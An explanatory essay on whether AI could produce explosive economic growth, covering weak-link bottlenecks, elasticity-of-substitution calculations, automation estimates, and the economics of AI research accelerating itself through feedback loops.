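Jones also doubts that more machines would always mean more output. If AI drove every car, adding a million more cars wouldn't get anyone across town faster and might make traffic worse. To make travel many times more productive, someone would have to invent a much faster way to travel, then replace the roads, vehicles and airports. Research has similar limits. If the next step in physics requires a larger particle collider, even a brilliant AI has to wait for it. This objection is stronger than doubting that AI can do every job, because even if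 AI could, a in the first formula would fall as machines multiplied.

Davidson answers that a lot of growth would need little new infrastructure. Copies of an expert AI could give everyone as much medical advice, teaching or legal help as they wanted, and could guide less skilled workers through difficult jobs. He adds that some people already consume more than $1 million of goods a year, about 100 times the world average. If AI brought everyone up to that level in 18 years, growth would be about 30% a year without any new kinds of goods.

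Jones calls the second suggestion a different theory, about poor people catching up with rich ones. Poor countries often lag because of corruption, conflict or insecure property, and he sees no argument that AI would fix these. Davidson responds that a shortage of skills also holds them back, since highly skilled migrants to poor countries usually earn nearly as much as they would in rich ones. This supports Davidson's case, but AI would still be used under the same governments.

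Jones and Davidson also disagree about how far cheap AI services could raise output before other things held it back. Jones calculates that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson calculates a fourfold increase, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two-thirds. Jones's figure implies an elasticity of about 0.37. At 30% annual growth, a fourfold increase would take a little over five years and a 50% increase about a year and a half, so whether partial automation could produce a sustained boom depends on this elasticity.

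Jones and Davidson end the exchange closer than they began. Jones finds a decade of 30% growth "more plausible" than a sustained rate, and Davidson agrees that explosive growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last. A decade at 30% would make the world about 14 times richer. Davidson thinks growth could stay that high for longer if GDP included what AI systems and robots consume, because that consumption could keep growing after people had most of what they wanted.

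## Would the tasks AI cannot do hold back the whole economy?

Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagree about how much income would rise if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, but both put a limit on the rise because people would still have to do the other half no faster than before. Charles Jones calls these slow tasks "weak links". He and many other growth economists think they could hold back an economy full of AI, much as a few rubber seals that failed in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, regardless of how well its other parts worked.

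### Why a fast-improving industry can shrink

A computer chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. At 1970s prices, today's computing would be worth far more than everything else people produce, but its price has collapsed. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though firms use vastly more computing than they did in 2000.

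The same thing happened earlier in farming. Total factor productivity on American farms grew 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, nearly three times as fast as in private business overall. By 2021 it was about ten times its 1950 level. People didn't want to eat ten times as much, so food became cheaper and farming's share of the economy shrank.

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why costs rise in industries where productivity barely improves. A string quartet still needs four players, and a piece takes them about as long to perform as it did two centuries ago. Musicians' pay has still risen many times over, because otherwise they would leave for jobs where productivity has grown. This makes concerts more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. As spending shifts towards industries that improve slowly, the growth rate of the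 whole economy moves towards theirs.

### Combining fast and slow tasks

Whether spending shifts this way depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written σ. Economists usually combine tasks with a constant-elasticity formula. For two groups of tasks it is

Y = (a × F^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × S^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is the output of the fast-improving tasks, S is the output of the slow ones, and a is the share of spending that goes on the fast tasks at the start. Y, F and S all start at 1. With σ at 0.5, the formula reduces to

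Y = 1 / (a/F + (1 − a)/S)

Suppose people spend half their income on data processing and half on nursing, and AI improves only data processing.

| Data processing | Total output | Share of spending on data processing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0 |

For people to use ten times as much data processing with the same amount of nursing, the price of data processing has to fall a hundredfold relative to that of nursing. Spending on data processing then falls to a tenth of what it was, relative to spending on nursing. Total output never more than doubles, because nursing ends up taking almost all spending and the amount of nursing has not grown.

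The limit depends on r, the share of spending that goes at the start on tasks AI can't improve. With unlimited improvement everywhere else, output rises to

(1/r)^(σ/(1−σ))

times its original level. If σ is 0.5, output can rise at most tenfold when 10% of tasks remain and a hundredfold when 1% remain. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by 2%. With the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1%. They also consider AI that does all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of workers' pay, or a third of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.3, even infinite productivity in that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

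### When workers move to the remaining tasks

These calculations leave out what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. If they can do the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them, output of those tasks rises too. If people start out doing every task and AI takes over half, each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and the limit with σ at 0.5 rises from two to four. If only a tenth of the tasks remain, each gets ten times as many workers, and the limit rises from ten to a hundred.

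| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.5, workers stay put | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay put | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

Whether workers can move to other jobs matters as much as the elasticity does. A real economy would fall somewhere between the two cases, since an accountant can't quickly become a nurse and may never be as good at it. New nurses also need hospitals. In the example where AI does all cognitive work, suppose every office worker moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already there. GDP would rise by 48% instead of about 19%. The gain would be limited because twice as many people would share the same buildings, tools and vehicles until investment provided more.

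### Steady growth during a century of automation

Machines have been taking over tasks since long before AI, and American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a paper by Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, explains how growth can stay steady while automation continues. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, gives a simple version of their model in *The Great Inflection*, his 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu.

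In a hypothetical example, inventing new technology takes a great many tasks, all of them essential. Each task needs 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find. Machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, which frees 1% of the workers to help with the rest. The two effects cancel, so technology keeps improving at the same rate. People would still be doing half of the tasks after 69 years and a tenth after 229. Growth speeds up only if machines take over tasks faster or eventually do all of them.

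In the full model Jones and Tonetti describe, the pace of automation is taken as given, and machines don't get better at tasks they already do. Growth can stay modest even when machines do nearly everything, but it can also become explosive if AI takes over all the tasks in both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to American growth. They estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over that period, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of total factor productivity growth would have disappeared, because machines would have become extremely good at tasks that mattered less and less to total output.

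These results depend heavily on estimates from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti used its Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far each was automated in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half the estimated pace, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

If the estimates are roughly right, though, partial automation can produce very large gains. The share of tasks left to people fell from 67% to 19%. With an elasticity of 0.3 and workers free to move, that decline makes output per worker about six times as large, provided investment keeps up. Over 73 years, that is 2.5% a year, enough to account for nearly all the growth in output per worker. If AI cut the human share by the same proportion again, from 19% to about 5%, in ten years, growth would average about 20% a year. The historical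 record is therefore evidence against fast growth only if AI takes over tasks at roughly the old pace.

### Growth paths with weak links

Jones and Tonetti also built a model of the future in which the pace of automation can change. In the model, part of the economy's output funds research, and the resulting ideas let machines take over more tasks in both research and production.

In the first scenario, machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. In the second scenario, every kind of machine improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people must always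 do some tasks.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers are still changing. In slides from May 2026, growth in the second scenario reaches 13% by 2040 instead of just under 10%, while the first scenario is nearly the same.

Jones and Tonetti ran each scenario with three assumptions about the last few tasks: machines never do 3% of them, machines eventually do them all, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow scenario, the choice of assumption makes no visible difference for 75 years, so whether some task will always need a person hardly matters to growth this century. After that, growth explodes if machines can do everything and falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve, if they can't. In the fast scenario, the choice affects growth by the 2050s.

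In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones argues that AI must remove the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up much. In a talk of the same name, he gives radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves a lot besides reading scans. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. In Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article takes the article to mean that AI's effect on total growth will be small for some time, even if AI itself improves quickly.

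*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that weak links are the main reason the two groups disagree. But people who accept weak links can still expect much faster growth. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, partly because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Jones and Tonetti describe their two scenarios as extremes, but the computer industry's past record doesn't limit how quickly AI could take over tasks.

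### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI, estimating that it will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over a decade. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) explains that he combined evidence on which tasks generative AI affects with estimates of how much it cuts their cost. Suppose, for illustration, that AI affects tasks that make up 5% of all costs and makes them 15% cheaper. The economy then saves 0.75% in total, or less than 0.08% a year over ten years.

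Acemoglu assumes that firms can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks in that time, and that AI will save less on complicated, context-dependent tasks than on the easier ones that researchers have mostly studied. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year, at least seven times his figure.

Both estimates assume that AI does a fairly small part of the economy's work, and neither covers the case where it does 90%. Even the higher estimate is only about a fortieth of the 27 extra percentage points that explosive growth would need, so the two are much closer to each other than to forecasts of explosive growth.

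### The last tasks are worth the most

In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu accepts that weak links exist but thinks they could make growth more explosive. With σ at 0.5 and no workers moving between tasks, automating the first 1% of tasks raises output by 1%. When only 2% of tasks are left, automating half of them doubles output. Each bottleneck holds back a growing amount of productivity elsewhere, and removing it releases that productivity all at once. The slow tasks also take a rising share of spending, which gives investors a strong reason to work on them.

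Clancy replies that investors have always had this incentive. Wages have risen, research spending has grown enormously, and machines have freed huge numbers of people for other work, yet American growth has stayed at about 2%. He thinks Besiroglu's account is missing something.

Besiroglu answers that earlier machines each automated a small part of production and often required firms to reorganise everything around them. An AI that could do whatever a person can do would take over many tasks at once and fit into existing jobs. Engineers also had to design each earlier machine, whereas adding computing power makes an AI system better at many tasks at once, and firms can buy computing power much faster than they can train engineers. These are good reasons to expect faster automation, but they assume that very general AI will arrive, which is part of the dispute.

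Besiroglu also argues that full automation isn't necessary, because a temporary surge in growth of the kind he and Erdil describe could be enough. In the debate, he says output could rise tenfold or a hundredfold even if a quarter of all tasks could never be automated.

The formula supports this only for some values of the elasticity σ. If workers can move freely, a tenfold rise in output requires a σ of about 0.4, and a hundredfold rise requires 0.7. At 0.3, output can rise at most about sevenfold. If workers stay where they are, that limit falls to 1.8 times, so no number of AI systems could double output.

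How quickly the gain arrives matters just as much. A 16-fold rise, the limit for an elasticity of 0.5 with a quarter of tasks remaining, means growth of 32% a year if it takes ten years, 5.7% if it takes 50 and 2.8% if it takes a century. Clancy and Besiroglu define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or 20% a year, for a decade or more. Ten years at 20% is a sixfold rise, so even the sevenfold limit would qualify if AI reached it within ten years.

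Clancy doubts that AI would move that fast, because of what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots have to work in the physical world. Many jobs leave no written data for AI to learn from, so it might have to learn them as slowly as a human apprentice does. Crops and diseases take time to develop. People go to concerts even though they can hear better performances on recordings, and they may not want a cheaper teacher or judge who isn't human. Some work, such as political campaigning or advertising for rival products, mostly cancels itself out, so more intelligence on both sides adds little.

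Besiroglu thinks engineers could get around several of these delays. A company could test a hundred rocket designs at once rather than one a year, and better simulations could replace some experiments. He says that anyone who claims a material will stop growth should show that the economy needs it, that nothing can replace it, and that even a huge effort couldn't raise its supply tenfold. Clancy responds that no single bottleneck has to last. Different bottlenecks would slow different industries, while industries without any would see their products become cheap and would come to make up little of GDP.

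Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, though he ended by saying that anything from 25% to 75% would be reasonable. Clancy put the chance at 10% to 20%. Clancy's historical argument is the best evidence about ordinary automation, but it is weak evidence about automation several times faster.

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) combines parts of both views in a model where AI learns each task from data that the economy generates by doing it. If the amount of capital is fixed, the last tasks take a very long time to automate. The human share of tasks falls as a power of time. If it fell in inverse proportion to time, for example, an economy that took 20 years to reach 10% would take 200 to reach 1%. If people can invest in more capital, however, growth in the model still explodes at a finite date even when tasks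 are hard to substitute for one another, though the slow automation of the last tasks delays it.

### How long a mixed economy can accelerate

The same formula shows what happens to total growth when one part of the economy accelerates and the rest doesn't. The economy's growth rate is the average of the two parts' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending:

g = s × (growth of the fast part) + (1 − s) × (growth of the slow part)

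When the fast part of the economy speeds up, it pushes overall growth (g) up. But when the elasticity of substitution between the fast and slow parts (σ) is below 1, the fast part's share of the economy (s) falls as its output grows, which pulls overall growth down.

Suppose the fast part follows a hyperbola with Roodman's exponent of 0.55 and starts growing at 5% a year, the slow part doesn't grow, and σ is 0.5. On its own, the fast part would reach infinite output in year 36.

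| Slow part's share of spending at the start | Total growth at the start | Peak total growth | Year of the peak | Limit on total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0% | 5.4% | 21 | 5 times |
| 10% | 4.5% | 8.4% | 27 | 10 times |
| 1% | 5.0% | 31% | 34 | 100 times |

In each case, total growth peaks when the fast part's share has fallen to 45%, then drops towards zero even as the fast part keeps accelerating. With 20% of spending on slow tasks, an explosion in the other 80% would be hardly noticeable in GDP, but with 1%, GDP would grow explosively for a few years. If σ were 0.3, total growth would start to fall once the fast part's share dropped below 76%.

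Fast growth can therefore remain confined to one part of the economy in the statistics, even when that part starts out as most of the economy. These figures assume that nothing moves between the two parts. If the fast part released workers or made tools that helped nurses and builders, the slow part would grow too, and the peak would be higher and come later.

### What the evidence says about the elasticity

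Nearly all of economists' many estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2022 review that finds an average of 0.3 across earlier studies, and two other papers with ranges of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include cases where firms respond to higher wages by shifting tasks from workers to machines. The elasticity between the tasks themselves should therefore be lower, which is why Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Benjamin Jones's figure for half-automation implied 0.37, close to theirs, while Davidson's two-thirds is near the top of the range of estimates they cite.

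Computers' share of income has fallen by 30% since 2000, which is also evidence that the elasticity is below 1. If it were above 1, the share would have risen as computing became more abundant. But the fall is surprisingly small. With an elasticity of 0.3 and computers confined to the same tasks, a tenfold rise in computing per unit of output would have cut the share more than 200-fold. Fitting the formula to the actual fall gives an elasticity of about 0.86 if computing per unit of output rose tenfold, and 0.93 if it rose a hundredfold.

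The likely explanation is that computers kept taking over new tasks as the old ones became cheap. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The lower one applies if machines keep doing the same tasks, and the higher one if they keep taking on new ones. Forecasts depend heavily on which figure is used. If productivity in half of all tasks rose without limit and workers stayed in their current tasks, output would rise by about 35% at an elasticity of 0.3 and more than 50-fold at 0.86.

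Neither figure comes from conditions like those advanced AI would create. Researchers estimate elasticities from moderate changes in wages and prices, but the formula depends on the same value holding when one input is a million times more abundant. Computers are a more extreme case. They spread into new tasks for decades while American growth stayed at about 2%, but they spread slowly and always left plenty of tasks that only people could do.

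## Can AI research accelerate without the rest of the economy?

AI research may be the smallest part of the economy that could speed up on its own. Most of the work happens on computers, and it produces tools that can do more of the same work. A shortage of nurses or builders would hold back GDP, but it wouldn't directly stop a laboratory from finding better ways to train its models.

People often call this prospect recursive self-improvement, which can mean anything from a technology that helps improve itself to one that does so without human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask specifically whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the supply of researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing. They conclude that the feedback from AI to AI research is probably too weak for that now, but that it is getting stronger.

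### From better algorithms to better AI and back

An AI company trains a model by running a learning algorithm on a large amount of data. A better algorithm needs less computing power to reach the same result. The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. A company can use such savings to train a more capable model on the same chips. If the new model helps researchers find the next savings sooner, this creates a feedback loop.

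Many technologies have feedback loops like this without explosive growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how strong the loop is.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of the loop by drawing it as a graph. Each arrow runs from an input to something it helps produce, and has an elasticity, the percentage by which the product rises when the input rises by 1%. Two paths lead from the efficiency of today's algorithms to the improvements researchers make next year. The first is direct, because existing techniques can make new ones easier or harder to find. The second runs through AI, because better algorithms make more capable models, which help find more improvements. Multiplying the elasticities along each path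 gives its strength, and adding the results gives the strength of the whole loop.

Suppose the direct path has a strength of 0.5. On the other path, algorithms that are 1% better make AI 2% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable finds 0.2% more improvements a year. That path has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the total is 0.9. If AI that is 1% more capable found 0.3% more improvements a year, the total would be 1.1. The table shows both cases, with efficiency starting at 100 and initially growing 10% a year, and all outside inputs held constant.

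| Algorithmic efficiency | Annual growth with a total of 0.9 | Annual growth with a total of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10% |
| 200 | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| 1,600 | 7.6% | 13.2% |
| 102,400 | 5% | 20% |

The threshold is 1 because a larger total needs larger improvements to keep growing at the same rate. With a strength of 0.9, if researchers add 10 points in the first year to an efficiency of 100, they add 18.7 points a year once efficiency reaches 200, so growth slows from 10% to about 9.3%. In traditional industries, where ideas get harder to find, the strength of the direct path is well below 1. Any acceleration in AI research would therefore have to come from the path through AI.

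### The 15% threshold

To compare this condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually improve when research effort rises by 1%. One estimate comes from past growth. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, according to a 2024 study. Research effort also roughly tripled each year, since staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Because efficiency and effort grew at about the same rate, the estimated return is about 1.

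The effect of efficiency on capability can be estimated with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. In past models, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points, or 0.065 points for each 1%. If a 1% better algorithm adds as much capability as 1% more compute, it also adds about 0.065 points.

Nobody has measured the middle number, the effect of capability on research, so they calculate how large it would have to be. A 1% better algorithm adds 0.065 points of capability. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if that gain makes research about 1% more productive, or about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15% more productive.

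The best available estimate is that each point raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In a later Anthropic survey, engineers estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

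Even 9% is probably too high for the whole period. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and people's work is only one input to research. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that gain would be only 2% to 4% per point.

But recent gains may be larger than the average. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the most recent gains would be 15% per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

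The threshold is also uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The next table shows the threshold for several of these estimates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

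With the highest estimate, from 2026, the 9% figure would be above the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation helps identify what to measure, but it is too rough to establish which side of the threshold the laboratories are on.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, its strength is about 0.6, so any initial gain in algorithmic efficiency eventually grows to 2.5 times its original size. AI can therefore make a laboratory's progress much faster even while the laboratory still depends on growing inputs from outside.

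### What the laboratories report about themselves

Most evidence about how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these companies' 2026 measurements.

| Measure | Company | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own productivity with Claude | Anthropic | About 4 times as high |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
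| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | Anthropic | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |
| Share of research compute used to run AI for internal coding | OpenAI | 100 times as large after six months |

All four measures are self-reported, and none measures how much faster AI improves as a result. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI's figure shows that the company increasingly thinks AI coding is worth paying for, but the share must have started below 1% to rise 100-fold. Still, all four measures point in the same direction, which is reasonable evidence that the loop has strengthened.

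Tests of AI working alone give a more mixed picture. Models usually beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complicated debugging. METR also compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The AI found its first improvements more cheaply, but gained very little after spending a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on one problem, but it fits the idea that AI quickly uses up the easy ideas and struggles to find harder ones.

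### If AI did all the research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would be certain. But even with full automation, progress would slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares these two effects. If AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Progress accelerates if doubling the number of researchers eventually more than doubles efficiency again. Eth and Davidson conclude that software has probably improved faster than the number of human researchers has grown, which suggests that this condition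 holds. If so, AI could become far more advanced within months, even without more chips.

Their result differs from the 9% estimate mainly because they assume full automation. At 9% per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency makes today's research a little under 50% more productive. With full automation, the same gain would double the research workforce. The return to research would still matter. If efficiency tripled each year while the number of researchers doubled, the return would be 1.6, but if the number of researchers also tripled, the return would be only 1. The staff figures Cunningham and colleagues use fit either case, so it isn't clear from history that the return is above the threshold.

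Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this comparison of growth rates the conventional approach, but warns that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, a thousand researchers can't finish the series a thousand times as fast as one. A laboratory that suddenly gained millions of AI researchers could therefore get much less from each one than past growth in human staff would suggest.

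Researchers also differ in ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of compute. Making AI more efficient won't help with tasks it can't do at all.

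Predicting that AI research will be automated is therefore different from predicting that it will speed up. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor unaided. An August 2025 study by METR covered the pace of progress instead. Experts gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

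### How long each round takes

The models above treat progress as continuous, as if a better algorithm could immediately be used to find the next one. In practice, a laboratory has to test the algorithm, train a new model with it and start using that model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the length of one such round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can be hyperbolic.

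Suppose AI capability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If progress is continuous, capability becomes infinite after one year. But if progress comes in year-long rounds, capability rises to 2 after the first round, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. Growth is still superexponential, but capability is always finite. Reaching infinity in a finite time would take infinitely many rounds, so their lengths would have to shrink toward zero fast enough to add up to a finite total.

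Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI takes over the work of doubling the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years, and the next takes one because the AI now runs twice as fast. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

Real rounds probably can't keep shrinking like this. An AI system can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but better training takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. The fastest changes affect only a small part of what makes AI capable, so Ord expects them to run out unless the slower parts improve too. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up as machines replaced human researchers, settle at a faster exponential rate, and eventually level off. A minimum round length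 rules out infinite growth, but if each round doubled capability and the shortest possible round took a month, capability could still rise about 4,000-fold in a year.

Ord also warns that whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The 15% threshold would also change on another scale, but the result of the test behind it would not, because changing the scale changes two of the three numbers in opposite directions.

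### Chips, experiments and data

A laboratory usually can't tell whether a new training method works until it has tried it on a model. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. If AI produced a hundred times as many ideas but the laboratory had no more chips, it would have to wait to test most of them.

How much a shortage of compute would limit AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Suppose each accounts for half of research spending, and AI multiplies the work of researchers by 100 while compute for experiments stays the same. Research output doubles if the elasticity is 0.5, rises tenfold if it is 1, and rises about 30-fold if it is 2. The elasticity would be high if researchers could make up for scarce compute by choosing experiments better or running smaller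 ones.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, so one of the most important numbers in the debate is still unknown. They also note that experiments may need more compute as models get bigger.

Compute may limit algorithms in another way. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which algorithms stop making AI more capable once they become too advanced for the available compute. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would then be unable to improve its AI beyond a certain point, however good its researchers were.

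On the other hand, researchers may have focused on large-scale methods because they expected to get more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they could look for methods that work better on a small scale, as many university laboratories already do. No leading laboratory has had to work with fixed compute, so past progress doesn't show how much one could achieve under that limit.

Data may also be scarce. Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out poor training text probably gives a one-time gain, but AI may be able to create new exercises for later models to learn from. This should be easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers.

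### Help from other sectors

A laboratory that depends on outside inputs could still accelerate if its own progress helped increase the supply of those inputs. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this as a network of research sectors. Advances and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research in all of them.

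Suppose software research and chip research each have a loop strength of 0.8, so neither can accelerate alone. If a 1% advance in either one also raises annual improvements in the other by 0.3%, the combined strength is 1.1 and both accelerate. If that spillover is only 0.1%, the combined strength is 0.9 and neither does. For larger networks, Cunningham and colleagues state the same test using the dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the sectors reinforce one another. Growth accelerates when the eigenvalue is above 1.

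The revenue loop works similarly. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and research. In a simple version of the condition, from World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. If the loop inside the laboratory has a strength of 0.6, the economic loops must add more than 0.4 for the total to exceed 1.

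The output in this loop can be GDP or a single company's revenue. A small company can buy far more chips without waiting for the economy to grow, as long as its purchases don't raise chip prices much. It can therefore grow faster than the economy for a while, but not for long at the present pace. If AI companies' spending started at 0.1% of world output and tripled every year, it would reach 100% in a little over six years. The loop also depends heavily on investors, who currently pay for most of the laboratories' spending because they expect future revenue. Local opposition can also slow the loop. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

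Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The result shows that a little automation in other sectors could matter a lot, but it assumes that software research is already fully automated. It is also a poor example of AI research accelerating without the rest of the economy, since spillovers and rising output help drive the acceleration. This makes it closer to the broad growth Hanson expected than to the runaway AI project that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about.

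### What would reach GDP

AI could become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The loop in which AI improves AI needs only the narrow capabilities to continue.

Suppose the growth of algorithmic efficiency rises from 10% to 20% a year. If each 1% gain used to raise broad capabilities by 0.5% but now raises them by only 0.25%, broad capabilities still grow 5% a year. AI research has accelerated without speeding up the growth of what AI can do for the rest of the economy. This could happen if AI learned quickly from problems whose answers a computer can check, but lacked good data about messier work such as managing people or caring for patients.

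AI research is unlikely to accelerate in complete isolation from the rest of the economy. Programming and mathematics are useful outside AI laboratories, and a system built to score well on narrow tests might discover a way of learning that helps with everything else. AI research could also stop accelerating before it affected the wider economy. If AI improved only the parts of training that account for half its cost, training could never become more than twice as efficient. The acceleration would then end unless AI also began to improve the other half.

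Even broad improvements would affect some fields sooner than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computational biology. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less because they need slow or expensive experiments. The paper still argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. That would probably raise GDP a great deal, but new inventions don't add much to output until people can build and use them.

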